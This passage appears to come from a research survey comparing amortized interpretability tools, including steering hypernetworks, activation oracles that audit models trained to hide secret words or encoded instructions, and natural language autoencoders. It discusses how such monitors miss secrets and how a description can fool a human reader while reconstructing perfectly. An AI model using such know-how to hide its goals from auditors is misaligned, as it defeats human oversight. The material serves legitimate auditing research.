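3. It outputs a vector v, which turns a fixed 128-dimensional subspace R′ into a new one by reflection: R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv).
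4. It makes the swap in the new subspace at the chosen tokens.

The reflection keeps the new directions perpendicular, but it also severely limits which subspace the network can produce. It leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so at least 127 of the 128 dimensions stay fixed. The subspaces for "country" and "latitude" therefore share at least 126 dimensions, and the network has to separate the two attributes using the remaining dimensions or the choice of tokens.

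Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B with 23 attributes of five entity types, such as cities and Nobel laureates. The symmetric version in the table must treat the two prompts alike when it chooses tokens.

| Method | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| MDAS | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network for all types | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 76.9 |
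| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network for all types | 54.8 |

HyperDAS and MDAS produce answers of different forms, so HyperDAS's lead isn't a negative amortization gap. HyperDAS can select its tokens, and it selected more than one token 53% of the time. Its subspace can also depend on the two prompts. When Sun and colleagues removed the transformer's access to the model's activations, HyperDAS's score on cities fell from 82.4 to 76.1, still above MDAS's 66.9.

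These experiments don't measure how HyperDAS handles unseen concepts. The test prompts were new, but all 23 attributes had appeared in training.

### Finding a feature or imposing one

A network this flexible could score well without finding where the model stores anything. Sun and colleagues discovered one such shortcut during development. If the description specifies the latitude but the base prompt asks for the country, the correct result is no change. A network that detects the mismatch can produce this result by not intervening, without learning separate subspaces for the two attributes. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

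Another problem is that the network can blend activations from several tokens in a swap during training, which brings it closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. A penalty discourages blending, but its weight matters. In an example with occupations, networks trained with no penalty, a moderate one and a very strong one all scored about 94 when they could blend. When each token had to pair with just one other, the networks trained with no penalty and with a very strong one failed.

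The final network still intervened in some odd places. When prompts were written in the JSON data format, it often intervened in deep layers on punctuation, where attributes were not previously known to be stored. For city names of three tokens, it usually copied from the last token of one name into the second-to-last token of the other. If a concept has a location, reading it and changing it should happen in the same place. Enforcing this symmetry removed nearly all of HyperDAS's lead over MDAS, and the symmetric network for all entity types barely beat doing nothing. This weakens the case that HyperDAS locates concepts, although the symmetric version may just be harder to train.

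### Steering vectors for unseen concepts

A steering vector only has to change the model's behaviour in the requested way, so it doesn't need to match the place where the model stores the concept. In *HyperSteer*, Sun and colleagues used AxBench, a steering benchmark with about 16,000 instructions based on labels of SAE features. Each instruction came with 72 prompts and target responses, and the hypernetwork learned to output vectors that make the steered model produce those responses. They built three variants:

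- The description-only variant reads the steering instruction and nothing else.
- The in-context variant also reads the prompt, as text placed after the instruction.
- The cross-attention variant reads the instruction and the steered model's activations on the prompt.

A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the prompt, how well it expressed the concept, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0. "Seen" concepts were in the training data, but the test prompts were always new.

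| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector per concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Description-only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| In-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Prompting, which puts the request into the model's input, involves no training on these concepts. It did slightly better on the unseen set than on the seen one, so the unseen set is no harder, and the hypernetworks' lower scores there must come from not having trained on its concepts.

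On the smaller model, the cross-attention variant scored 0.608 on concepts it wasn't trained on, while ReFT-r1 vectors scored 0.509 on concepts they were trained on. Only the cross-attention variant can adapt its vector to each prompt, so this gap isn't clean evidence that a shared network beats per-instance optimization. ReFT-r1's direction is also trained to detect the concept, with a loss that penalizes activity outside the tokens where the direction responds most strongly, and the best direction for detection may not be the best one for steering.

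The description-only variant is a fairer match for ReFT-r1 because it also produces one direction per concept, and Sun and colleagues gave it a detection penalty too. On the smaller model, it tied with ReFT-r1 on seen concepts but scored 0.373 on unseen ones. They report no ReFT-r1 score for unseen concepts, but if ReFT-r1 did as well on those as on seen ones, the variant would be behind by about 0.14, or a little over a quarter of ReFT-r1's score.

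On Gemma-2-9B, the description-only variant scored 0.633 on unseen concepts, about the same as ReFT-r1's 0.630. But it scored 0.751 on seen concepts, so there must be single vectors that work much better than the ones ReFT-r1 finds. ReFT-r1 is therefore a weak solver on this model, and comparing against it understates the amortization gap. The difference between 0.751 and 0.633 suggests that the true shortfall on unseen concepts is at least about 0.12.

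Performance on unseen concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 helped about as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. Adding depth helped more on unseen concepts than on seen ones. In a small test with ten concepts, increasing the cross-attention network from 2 blocks to 20 raised its score from 0.549 to 0.623 on unseen concepts and from 0.707 to 0.733 on seen ones.

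Another small test compared the two ways of training an amortized network. A description-only network trained to copy finished ReFT-r1 vectors scored 0.511 on seen concepts and 0.375 on unseen ones. One trained to minimize the steering loss directly scored 0.517 and 0.340. Copying the solver's vectors was therefore no worse here, even though the solver was not very good.

### A closer match in image generators

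*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, on models that generate images from text. Its hypernetwork and LinEAS, the per-concept method it replaces, produce edits of the same form, which multiply each number in an activation by one learned value and add another.

The training loss compares the steered activations with activations from prompts that describe the concept. For each activation dimension, it sorts both sets of values and averages the distances between values of the same rank. If the steered values are 1, 4 and 2 and the target values are 3, 2 and 5, sorting gives 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 5, so the average distance is 1. The loss doesn't require matched pairs of prompts.

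CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns each of 32 sentences about a concept into a vector, and the hypernetwork takes the average of these vectors as input. Maiorca and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 618 visual concepts and tested it on 158 others, such as "underwater" and "vector graphics". They fitted LinEAS separately to each test concept. In each cell of the table, the first number measures how well the images match the concept, and the second measures how well they still match the original prompt.

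| Generator and concepts | LinEAS | HyperTransport |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2, seen | 0.280 / 0.432 | 0.295 / 0.404 |
| DMD2, unseen | 0.278 / 0.431 | 0.280 / 0.416 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, seen | 0.267 / 0.399 | 0.274 / 0.387 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, unseen | 0.264 / 0.398 | 0.266 / 0.390 |
| FLUX.2, seen (32 concepts) | 0.292 / 0.414 | 0.303 / 0.370 |
| FLUX.2, unseen | 0.269 / 0.417 | 0.267 / 0.396 |

On unseen concepts, HyperTransport expressed the concept about as well as LinEAS and lost 0.008 to 0.021 in fidelity to the prompt. For comparison, unsteered DMD2 images score 0.204 and 0.467. The loss from amortization therefore seems small. Producing an intervention on DMD2 took 0.26 seconds instead of about 16 minutes.

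HyperTransport minimizes absolute distances, while LinEAS minimizes squared ones. When Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport on squared distances too, it scored 0.271 and 0.437 on unseen concepts with DMD2, which is about nine-tenths of LinEAS's improvement in expressing the concept, with slightly better fidelity to the prompt. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. So part of HyperTransport's apparent match with LinEAS on concept expression comes from its loss, which steers more strongly.

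The choice of text encoder had much more effect on unseen concepts than on seen ones. In a test on DMD2, the concept score for seen concepts was 0.288 with a CLIP encoder and 0.282 with MiniLM, an encoder trained only on text. For unseen concepts, the scores were 0.270 with CLIP and 0.251 with MiniLM. A hypernetwork can memorize an intervention for each training concept with almost any encoding, but it can generalize to a new concept only if the encoding places similar-looking concepts near each other.

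Maiorca and colleagues also sorted the unseen concepts by distance from the nearest training concept. On DMD2, the nearest third scored 0.282 and the farthest third 0.284. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the score fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.257. Even the farthest third, which the researchers describe as a test of clear extrapolation, probably did not contain a new kind of feature, because all the concepts came from the same ten categories and apply to a whole image.

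### Newer steering networks

In *HyperSteer*, hypernetworks scored lower than prompting on unseen concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) used FLAS, a network that takes a concept and an activation and outputs a small change to the activation. FLAS applies this change over several steps, each starting from the result of the last. It uses no loss during these steps, so it is still fully amortized. On unseen AxBench concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, higher than prompting's 0.762 and 1.091 in the *HyperSteer* tests.

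We can learn little about the amortization gap from this result, because FLAS can make different changes at different tokens and no per-concept method in the comparison can. Its paths through activation space were curved and varied a lot between tokens, so a single vector may be a poor way to represent these changes. If so, the approximation gap matters more than the amortization gap.

The lead over prompting also depends on whether the score includes side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on 500 concepts and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall.

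### When sharing helps

A per-concept solver can overfit when it has few examples, while a shared network makes systematic errors on concepts that don't fit the common pattern. Suppose the solver's vector, fitted to n examples, has an expected squared error of 9/n, and the shared network's vector has an error of 1 regardless of n. The solver is then more accurate only when it has more than nine examples.

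Maiorca and colleagues found a similar reversal when they cut the description of each concept from 32 sentences to one. With one sentence, LinEAS overfitted. Its concept score on DMD2 rose to 0.307, but its fidelity to the prompt fell to 0.328, so the concept was replacing parts of the requested scene. HyperTransport scored 0.247 for concept and 0.435 for fidelity. On the average of the two scores, HyperTransport leads with one sentence (0.341 against 0.318) and LinEAS leads with 32 (0.355 against 0.348). This average is a crude measure, since even unsteered images get 0.336.

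Sharing might also act as regularization by ruling out answers that have a low loss for the wrong reason. More examples of one concept don't necessarily expose them, because such answers can be optima of the loss. A network with a positive amortization gap could then be more faithful than the solver.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a DAS optimum can mislead. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

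0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is therefore always x, which comes from the third value. The first value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the other input is 5. Copying the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second values instead changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again correct, at 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the inputs, and the swap transfers half of it to the dormant value, which then changes the output. Both directions have a perfect loss, so DAS can't distinguish them.

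The same thing can happen in a language model's MLP layers, which expand an activation into a longer list of numbers and then compress it. In GPT-2 Small, the compression takes 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues studied unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, and measured how much a swap along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

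| What the swap replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model get the right answer. The direction passed both checks in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

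Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction often has a disconnected part. In the toy network, they removed that part from the direction of the third value, which everyone considers the correct direction. A swap along the remaining part gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

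That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the toy output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. So the check doesn't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network either way. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden space swaps the roles of the two directions. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

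Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's final answer in only about 4% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% shift large for a single component, because several components normally contribute.

In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also object in their reply that such a direction will overfit, and may only make the model return the other prompt's answer. This objection supports pooling data, because a hypernetwork trained on many facts would have to find directions that follow some pattern across them.

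But pooling may not remove the illusion. The MLP direction for name order worked on new names and sentence templates, so it wasn't just overfitting. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. If nearly every concept has such a misleading direction, a shared network could learn to produce them all. HyperDAS reduces the risk mainly by working in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect these directions to be less common.

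## Language models that answer questions about activations

Verbalizers turn activations into words, whereas a hypernetwork turns words into directions in activation space. An auditor can ask a verbalizer almost anything, so one network has to handle a much wider range of queries than in the other three families.

### Activations in the prompt

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language. To get training activations with known contents, they put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary message and ran a language model on both. They had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction, then fine-tuned a copy of the language model to answer those questions from the activations on the message.

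The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are also fine-tuned copies of the model they explain, which we can call the target. Answering a query takes four steps:

1. The target reads a text, and the researcher saves its activations from one layer at some or all of the tokens.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle, with the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
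3. The oracle starts processing the prompt. After its second layer, the software adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle runs through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 uses norm matching, which rescales the saved activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h:

new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

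If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 200), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). Rescaling v lets the oracle accept vectors of any size, including differences between two activations. It also hides the original length of v, so the oracle can't answer questions that depend on that length. Pan and colleagues had overwritten h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting h after the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

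The training data consists of about one million examples from three tasks:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the saved activations, which come from web pages and chats.
- In 336,000, it answers yes/no questions based on seven classification datasets, for instance about sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true.
- In 64,000, it answers questions about instructions from the *LatentQA* data.

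Training took 10 hours on one GPU for a target with eight billion parameters.

### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned models. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, so these queries were well outside their training data. The answers also never appeared in the target model's input.

In the secret-word test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle read activations from a prompt that demanded the word and named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best white-box baseline (one that also uses the model's internals). That baseline was the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to get word predictions. In the hidden-constraint test, Llama-3.3-70B received an encoded instruction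 that it had learned to follow but not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best white-box baseline.

Black-box methods use only the model's text, and the best one worked by getting the model to complete a sentence like "The secret is...". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

The hardest test used biographies of 100 invented people. A target model learned each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes, then read only "My name is" and the name. The oracles for three open models answered questions about the attributes correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Its training differed from the others' in several ways, but changing the mixture of training data made little difference to the Haiku result, so the higher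 score may depend more on how Haiku stores such facts.

Fine-tuned models may be unusually easy for oracles to interpret. Narrow fine-tuning can add nearly the same vector to every activation, and oracles are good at detecting such vectors. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) added a weak "pirate" vector to a model. The oracle's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea" while the model's text still looked normal. Karvonen and colleagues mixed 90% ordinary chat data into the secret-word training to reduce this problem.

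### No best answer to measure against

Sparse coding has a loss that a search can minimize for any activation. A search at query time for the answer to an auditor's question would have no such loss to minimize, because the correct answer isn't known.

Knowing the correct answer in a test doesn't give researchers a clean optimum either. The correct answer, "moon", has the lowest loss whether or not the activation contains information about the moon, so a gap measured against it would include information that no tool could read from the activation. A fairer standard would be the best answer anyone could work out from the activation, but nobody knows how to compute that.

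The baselines stand in for this missing optimum. If a probe or the logit lens finds something the oracle misses, the information was there and the oracle failed to recover it. If they all fail, we learn very little. The 14% on biographies is hard to interpret because Karvonen and colleagues could not train a probe for comparison, since many attributes belonged to only three to five people. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a related set of biographies, training probes on 160 people and testing them on 40 others. The probes reached about 25%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would get at least 10% on average.

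A probe with more training data might score above 25%. The target models got over 80% when asked directly, but only about 55% on yes/no versions of the same questions, which is close to chance. They may retrieve most facts only when a question calls for them, in which case the activations on a bare name would contain few of those facts. The oracles could therefore be missing most of the information in the activations or almost none of it.

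The secret-word test allows a more controlled comparison. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) kept the oracle and the activations the same and changed only how they read the answer. They calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 possible words and chose the most probable word, instead of letting the oracle write freely.

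| Oracle | Free text | Choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

When the free-text answer was wrong, the oracle had usually written something generic, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. Guessing among the 20 words in those cases would add at most about 4 percentage points, so most of the improvement does not come from guessing. For Gemma-2-9B, the oracle had the information but left it out of its free-text answer in about a third of all samples. That fraction is a lower bound on how much free text loses, and measuring it requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal does not have.

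The result also depends on which activations the auditor picks. In a separate comparison of layers by Torrielli and colleagues, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from the layer halfway through the target and 41% of the time with those from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who used only the halfway layer might conclude that there was no secret.

### Variety and amount of training data

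Broader training data should help if unfamiliar queries are the problem. Karvonen and colleagues added the three tasks to the training data one at a time and measured performance on 12 combinations of model and test. Training on all three tasks gave the best result in ten combinations, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error.

Adding a task also adds examples, so they ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B:

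- 400,000 examples from the instruction and classification tasks
- 400,000 examples from all three tasks, with 60% from word prediction
- the full million from all three tasks

The second oracle beat the first on most measures, although it was trained on far fewer question-answer pairs. The third did best overall, so both variety and quantity helped. But the comparison adds only one new task, word prediction, so we can't tell whether variety in general helps or whether word prediction is a very good training task.

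### Answering from the recovered text

Word prediction may also encourage text inversion, in which an oracle answers from text it has reconstructed from the activations. This can make the oracle look better on tests than it is.

Li and colleagues tested how well text inversion works on questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. Across six tasks, a *LatentQA* verbalizer for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% correct, as did the plain model when it saw the text and no activations. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the input from the activations, and the plain model again averaged 64% when it answered from the reconstruction.

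A verbalizer's answers can also draw on facts it learned in its own training. Li and colleagues taught a verbalizer facts about invented people, then applied it to a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful tool would have recovered none of these facts. The verbalizer averaged 27% across the six attributes, about the same as the 24% it got on a target that had learned the facts. It had presumably recovered the names from the activations and answered from memory. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in their biography test because their oracles had not been trained on the biographies.

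Jakkli and colleagues tested for text inversion in realistic settings by keeping the text fixed and changing the target's situation. They wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a key fact missing, and had the target reason about each. They picked 54 uninformative snippets from the reasoning about the complete puzzles and spliced them into the reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle received the activations on those snippets from both versions. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases when asked whether the model was missing information. It never named the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete.

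They did not use a probe to check whether those activations differed in a readable way, so the failure may be partly due to the test. They did train a probe to detect sycophancy, here meaning that a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer. The probe's AUC was 0.77 and the oracle's was at most 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they tested the probe on its own training data, which gave it an unfair advantage.

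### Vague and invented answers

Many answers were too general to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues classified 49.4% of the oracle's responses about reasoning problems as vague, such as the response that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Specific answers were often made up. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. On arithmetic problems, the oracle repeatedly predicted "10" or "12" before the target answered, though the true answers ranged from −8369 to 2408.

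Training encourages both vague answers and plausible guesses. Every training example includes an answer, and none rewards a response that the activation is unreadable. A vague answer can keep the average error low when the details are hard to read, and a plausible guess sometimes matches the target text.

An oracle's own confidence ratings do not help identify its wrong answers. Torrielli and colleagues had four oracles rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave its wrong answers higher ratings, on average, than its correct ones.

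### A better recipe

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) changed the training in four ways and measured the results with AObench, a new set of tests on which a score of 0 means chance performance.

The most effective change was to replace the *LatentQA* questions. A language model read the target's written reasoning, split it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, which should discourage text inversion. This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using the target's own writing instead of web pages for word prediction, with no other changes, raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. The other two changes were to give the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and to double the strength of the added activation. All four changes together raised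 the score to 0.435.

The new questions at first produced more hallucinations that could be counted, because the oracle made more specific claims. Doubling the strength barely changed the overall score but raised the hallucination score (higher is better) from 79% to 85%. The researchers still consider the capability gains marginal and say hallucinations remain frequent.

They also found that some earlier tests had been too harsh. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's yes/no answers were right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no", but the probabilities behind those answers gave an AUC of 0.83. But Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs, so their low scores may be due more to differences between the models and datasets.

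When the researchers trained an oracle on a few narrow tasks, it consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. This suggests that one network can replace the separate probes if it is trained on the right questions, and that much of the loss elsewhere comes from distribution shift. However, in an early experiment, a model trained on the same tasks with the preceding text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle. The researchers consider this weak evidence, but it leaves open how much of the oracle's score requires activations.

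### Blind spots for familiar concepts

*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, found that training an oracle on a suspicious model did not make it an expert on that model.

The experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. For each copy, the researchers trained an oracle on that copy's activations, with the same standard tasks as before. They then compared three kinds of oracle on models that had learned to give hints. These are the results for models fine-tuned on secret-word data alone:

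| Activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon". When a model had both secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. On models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

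The activations contained the secret word, because the original oracle could read it. The oracle that failed to report the word also represented it internally. A probe on a late layer of that oracle could identify the word far more often than chance, although the oracle's output layer ranked it low. Switching off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the word.

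The training loss offers a likely explanation. A trace of "leaf" was probably present in nearly every training activation, but "leaf" was hardly ever the right answer. Ignoring the trace therefore didn't hurt performance on the training queries and may have removed a distraction. It causes errors only when an auditor asks about the secret. This is shift, in the sense used earlier, rather than rarity of the concept, and more examples of the same kind would not fix it.

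The study covers one model and five words, so we don't know how common such blind spots are. But an auditor who uses an oracle trained on the suspect model should at least compare its answers with those of an oracle trained on the original model.

### Preference training against invented details

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) introduce AVPO, a tool that relies entirely on text inversion, in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. AVPO first reconstructs the source text from one activation without being given a question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, the user can check whether the reconstruction already contained the error.

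After ordinary training on reconstruction, Zhao and colleagues add preference training. The network produces eight reconstructions of each training text, and each gets a score for how well it preserves the gist, a specific detail, and the names and numbers. The network learns to make higher-scoring reconstructions more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the combined score for gist and detail from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.475 for *LatentQA* and 0.423 for the activation oracle. Fine-tuning on the preferred reconstructions alone, without comparing them to worse ones, barely helped.

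The setup of these comparisons somewhat favours AVPO. Zhao and colleagues retrained the other tools on their own data and gave each tool only one activation, although oracles do better with many activations. The language model that judged the main results also supplied the scores for preference training.

A different model judged the tests on unfamiliar material. One of these tests used 250 one-sentence summaries of fictional patients, each with a name, age and sex.

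| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
| *LatentQA* | 90% | 9% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| No access to the summary | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names than the older tools. The rate was already 6% before preference training, so that training was not the reason. The two-stage design probably was, because a reconstruction can leave the name out, while the older tools have to answer a question about it. Some information was lost in preference training. Accuracy on sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than without the summary, and accuracy on age also dropped. The scores had rewarded the gist and one detail per text, which was seldom about a person's age or sex.

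It did help with the general meaning of unfamiliar texts. On 250 harmful requests, the score for recovering the user's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best of the older tools. But after four rounds, 28% of reconstructions of the main test texts consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from under 1%.

AVPO's target is always the text the model read, so its errors are easy to check. But a secret word or a concealed goal is not in that text, so a perfect reconstruction would leave it out.

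## Language models that describe activations for reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA learns to recover the activation itself, whereas AVPO learns to recover the text behind it. Training an NLA therefore needs no labelled answers, and every description can be scored by its reconstruction error, even when nobody knows what the activation contains. A search could minimize this error at query time, so the amortization gap is measurable in a way that it isn't for activation oracles.

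### From a vector to text and back

An NLA consists of two fine-tuned copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes one activation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor takes only the description and outputs a vector R(z). The loss is ‖h − R(z)‖², with every activation scaled to length 1.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses.
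2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the lowest loss more likely. The reconstructor goes on learning from the new descriptions.

A penalty for drifting too far from the first stage helps keep the text readable. Without the first stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

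FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from activations to their mean is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount.

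### Searching for a better description

The simplest way to get a lower bound on an NLA's amortization gap is to hold the reconstructor fixed, sample several descriptions of one activation and keep the best. Suppose eight descriptions have losses of 0.31, 0.27, 0.30, 0.22, 0.29, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.34. The average is 0.29 and the best is 0.22, so the average gap for a single description is at least 0.07.

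Nobody appears to have published this measurement for an NLA, although training produces the necessary data. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) sampled eight descriptions of each activation at every step of reinforcement learning.

Best-of-eight sampling can only find descriptions that the verbalizer was fairly likely to write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a more thorough search on a related problem, putting trained input vectors into words. It builds the text one sentence at a time, tries several continuations of each draft, and keeps the drafts with the lowest loss. This works because the loss of the opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole text. The search may work less well for NLAs, because the final paragraph, which describes the last token, matters far more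 for reconstruction than the paragraphs before it.

An informal experiment with an NLA trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text comes closest to measuring the gap. After the supervised stage, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact tokens but only 0.19 when given the verbalizer's attempt to quote them, so the verbalizer's average gap was at least 0.62 of the variance. In the same team's ordinary runs, the FVE was 0.61 with descriptions that Claude had written from the text and about 0.35 with the verbalizer's own.

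Reinforcement learning raised the quoting system's FVE from 0.19 to 0.67, so it probably closed much of this gap. But the reconstructor changed too, so we don't know how much of the gap remained.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a truer description

An exact quotation has a low loss and is true, but it is useless to an auditor who already has the text. A description can also have a low loss and contain false statements. Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader will learn from a description. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before processing the text, every reconstruction would be the same, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusions.

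Current NLAs don't seem to rely much on codes like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. More often, the details make no difference. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information known to be in the activation. Still, if changing a name barely affects the loss, a search that minimizes the loss will favor the right name only weakly, if at all.

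A search might also find false descriptions that score well on reconstruction. In Dingeto's tests on a small language model, an adversary edited false descriptions to raise their scores, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for being false.

Training for reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly calls the activation horizontal rules out two of the four. But the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero, so the reconstructor's lowest expected loss is 2 with or without the description.

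### How often the descriptions are wrong

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are statements that the text doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims about the text and used another model to check them. By this measure, 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

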